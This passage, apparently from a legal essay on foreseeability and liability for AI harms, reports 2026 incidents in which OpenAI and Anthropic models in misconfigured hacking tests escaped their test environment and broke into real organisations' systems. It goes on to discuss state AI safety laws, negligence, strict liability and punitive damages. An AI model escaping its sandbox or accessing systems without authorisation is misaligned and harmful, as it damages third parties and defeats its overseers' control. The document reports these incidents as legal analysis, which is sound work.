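Some harms remain unforeseeable even after testing. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020) argue in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* that some systems that learn from data can cause harm that nobody could foresee in the legal sense. Since foreseeability limits every kind of liability they examine, some victims might have no claim against anyone. They build on work by Curtis Karnow, who attributes the problem to complicated interactions between autonomous robots and their surroundings.

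Japanese case law would leave a smaller gap than this suggests because, as in the Ikoma tunnel fire case, the accused need not have foreseen the exact mechanism. A developer could foresee that a model might give a terrorist competent instructions without understanding the calculations inside it. If nobody had imagined the kind of harm that occurred, the developer could argue that it was unforeseeable, and that defence becomes more plausible as models become more capable.

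### How a record of precursors builds up

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had exploited an unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment, and had then entered the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, the news prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

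A fourth incident emerged in August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers all four. An outside partner had built the tests. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured it, leaving the models connected to the real internet. The fourth incident had happened in January, six months before OpenAI's disclosure, but Anthropic's first search missed it.

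That delay raises the question of what a company could have known from its own files. Before July there was no well-known example to look for, and even a search for exactly this kind of problem overlooked the one in the January transcript, so it is easier to say with hindsight that somebody should have read it. There is a better case that the company or its partner should have monitored an offline test for internet traffic while it was running, since they could have done this without predicting which organisation a model might attack.

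The same record can also look reassuring or alarming, depending on what one divides by.

| Record | Cases found | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first search | 3 incidents in about 141,000 transcripts | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 4 incidents in about 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |
| UK AISI's test of Mythos 5 | 9 runs out of 43 | 1 in 5 |

These rates are crude, since one incident may involve several transcripts and the institute counted a wider range of actions. Many of the 481 million transcripts came from work in which the model may have had no internet access, so they are weak evidence of safety. The last row probably overstates the danger from a released product, because the institute had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. After a disaster, a prosecutor would naturally start with the 1 in 5 rate. The JR West case involved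 the same difficulty, in choosing between two thousand curves and four.

Claiming ignorance becomes harder once such incidents are public. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju told Johnson that only the first organisation could say it had not known its models could behave this way. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that OpenAI called the behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented". Those words may have been fair in July, but a company that ran a similar test in December could not use them.

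Kajunju's argument is weaker under the law he was discussing, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is the main American law against hacking. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. A company can know that agents sometimes break into computers without knowing that one is doing so now. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told Tucker that it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to the company. Another former prosecutor, Michael Zweiback, thought the department had laws it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. A record of precursors is more useful for proving recklessness or negligence, because it is direct evidence of how obvious the danger had become.

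Much more would have to happen for break-ins like these to lead to mass deaths. Air France's earlier probe failures were a strong warning because the fatal accident began with the same failure. An AI catastrophe might begin with a hacked computer or with something else. The 2026 incidents make another unauthorised intrusion foreseeable, but a prosecutor would have to show more than these incidents to prove that a particular catastrophe was foreseeable.

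For now the incidents have led mainly to inquiries and civil claims. Nguyen and colleagues list investigations by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. OpenAI also faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, 2026). Florida's suit from June names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally and alleges that he and the company ignored internal and external safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). A court would need to see those warnings in their original form, along with any reassurance he received at the time.

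### Duties that apply before anyone is harmed

Three American states have passed laws that apply whether or not a disaster has happened. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

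New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in November 2026 that New York had opened registration for the developers the act covers. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

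The audits could be especially valuable in a later trial because nobody can recreate them after the event. An auditor who records how a company managed a danger in 2028 does not know what will happen in 2029, much as the foresight group in an experiment does not know the outcome.

California's duty to report critical safety incidents may not cover near-accidents. The law defines four kinds of incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. The known break-ins injured nobody, so a developer could argue that it had no duty to report them, although companies did disclose them. Justice Kusano thought TEPCO should have promptly reported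 a mere calculation, and a law based on that idea would also have to cover near-accidents. California partly fills the gap by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

The fines in California and New York fall on the developer, so an executive who decides to break the rules does not pay them personally. They are also small. Todd puts Anthropic's revenue in September 2026 at around $65 billion a year, and at that rate a company earns $1 million in about eight minutes. Executives may worry more about bad publicity, or about a violation being used as evidence in a later lawsuit.

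Florida's attorney general has proposed criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). This would avoid the need to find one guilty manager, but the penalties would still apply only after a chatbot had done something criminal.

### Negligence, strict liability and punitive damages

Civil law may reach a developer long before criminal law does, and scholars disagree about which rule should apply. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer at the software company Ivanti, gave Tucker the example of a tiger whose owner has not put a lock on its cage. Leaving off the lock is negligence. But under traditional common law, a tiger's keeper is usually liable for the injuries it causes even if he locked the cage carefully. This second rule would change more for AI companies.

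Erdélyi and Erdélyi survey the earlier debate. F. Patrick Hubbard thought existing American law, which balances costs and risks, already dealt well enough with injuries caused by sophisticated robots. David Vladeck preferred strict liability for self-driving cars where nobody can establish fault. Hindsight bias does little damage under such a rule, because liability follows from the bad outcome itself.

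The Erdélyis object that strict liability avoids the problem of foreseeability without solving it, and that imposing it too readily would punish innovation. They propose guarantee funds, at least partly financed by the AI industry, for victims whose lawsuits would be hopeless or too expensive. Such a fund could compensate people quickly, but it would do little to encourage care if a reckless company contributed as much as a cautious one.

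In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil supports strict liability for the dangers of advanced AI, but he acknowledges that strict liability can't deter a disaster too large for any company to pay for. He would therefore have courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. American courts normally reserve such damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so his proposal would change the law.

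An invented example shows how this would work. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. It also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a lesser accident of the same kind, one that the company could pay for. If the court adds $10 billion to the damages for the lesser accident, the company's expected payment for the catastrophic risk is

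0.1 × $10 billion = $1 billion

The company now has a financial reason to take the catastrophic risk seriously, and it pays while there is still a company to sue.

The proposal's serious weakness is that a court that has just seen an accident must estimate the chance of a similar catastrophe that didn't happen. Hindsight bias could easily inflate the estimate. If jurors put the chance at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the extra damages rise from $10 billion to $100 billion. Hastie and Viscusi already doubted that juries could set punitive damages sensibly in much simpler cases. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), Markus Anderljung, Matthew van der Merwe and Ketan Ramakrishnan are more cautious about relying on lawsuits. They treat civil liability as a complement to regulation, with limits when harms are very large.

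Weil also favours requiring developers to carry insurance. An insurer must set a premium before any accident and loses money if it charges too little, so the premium would give courts an independent, earlier estimate of the risk. But insurers limit what they will pay, so the premium would cover only harm below that limit, which leaves out most of the harm from a catastrophe.
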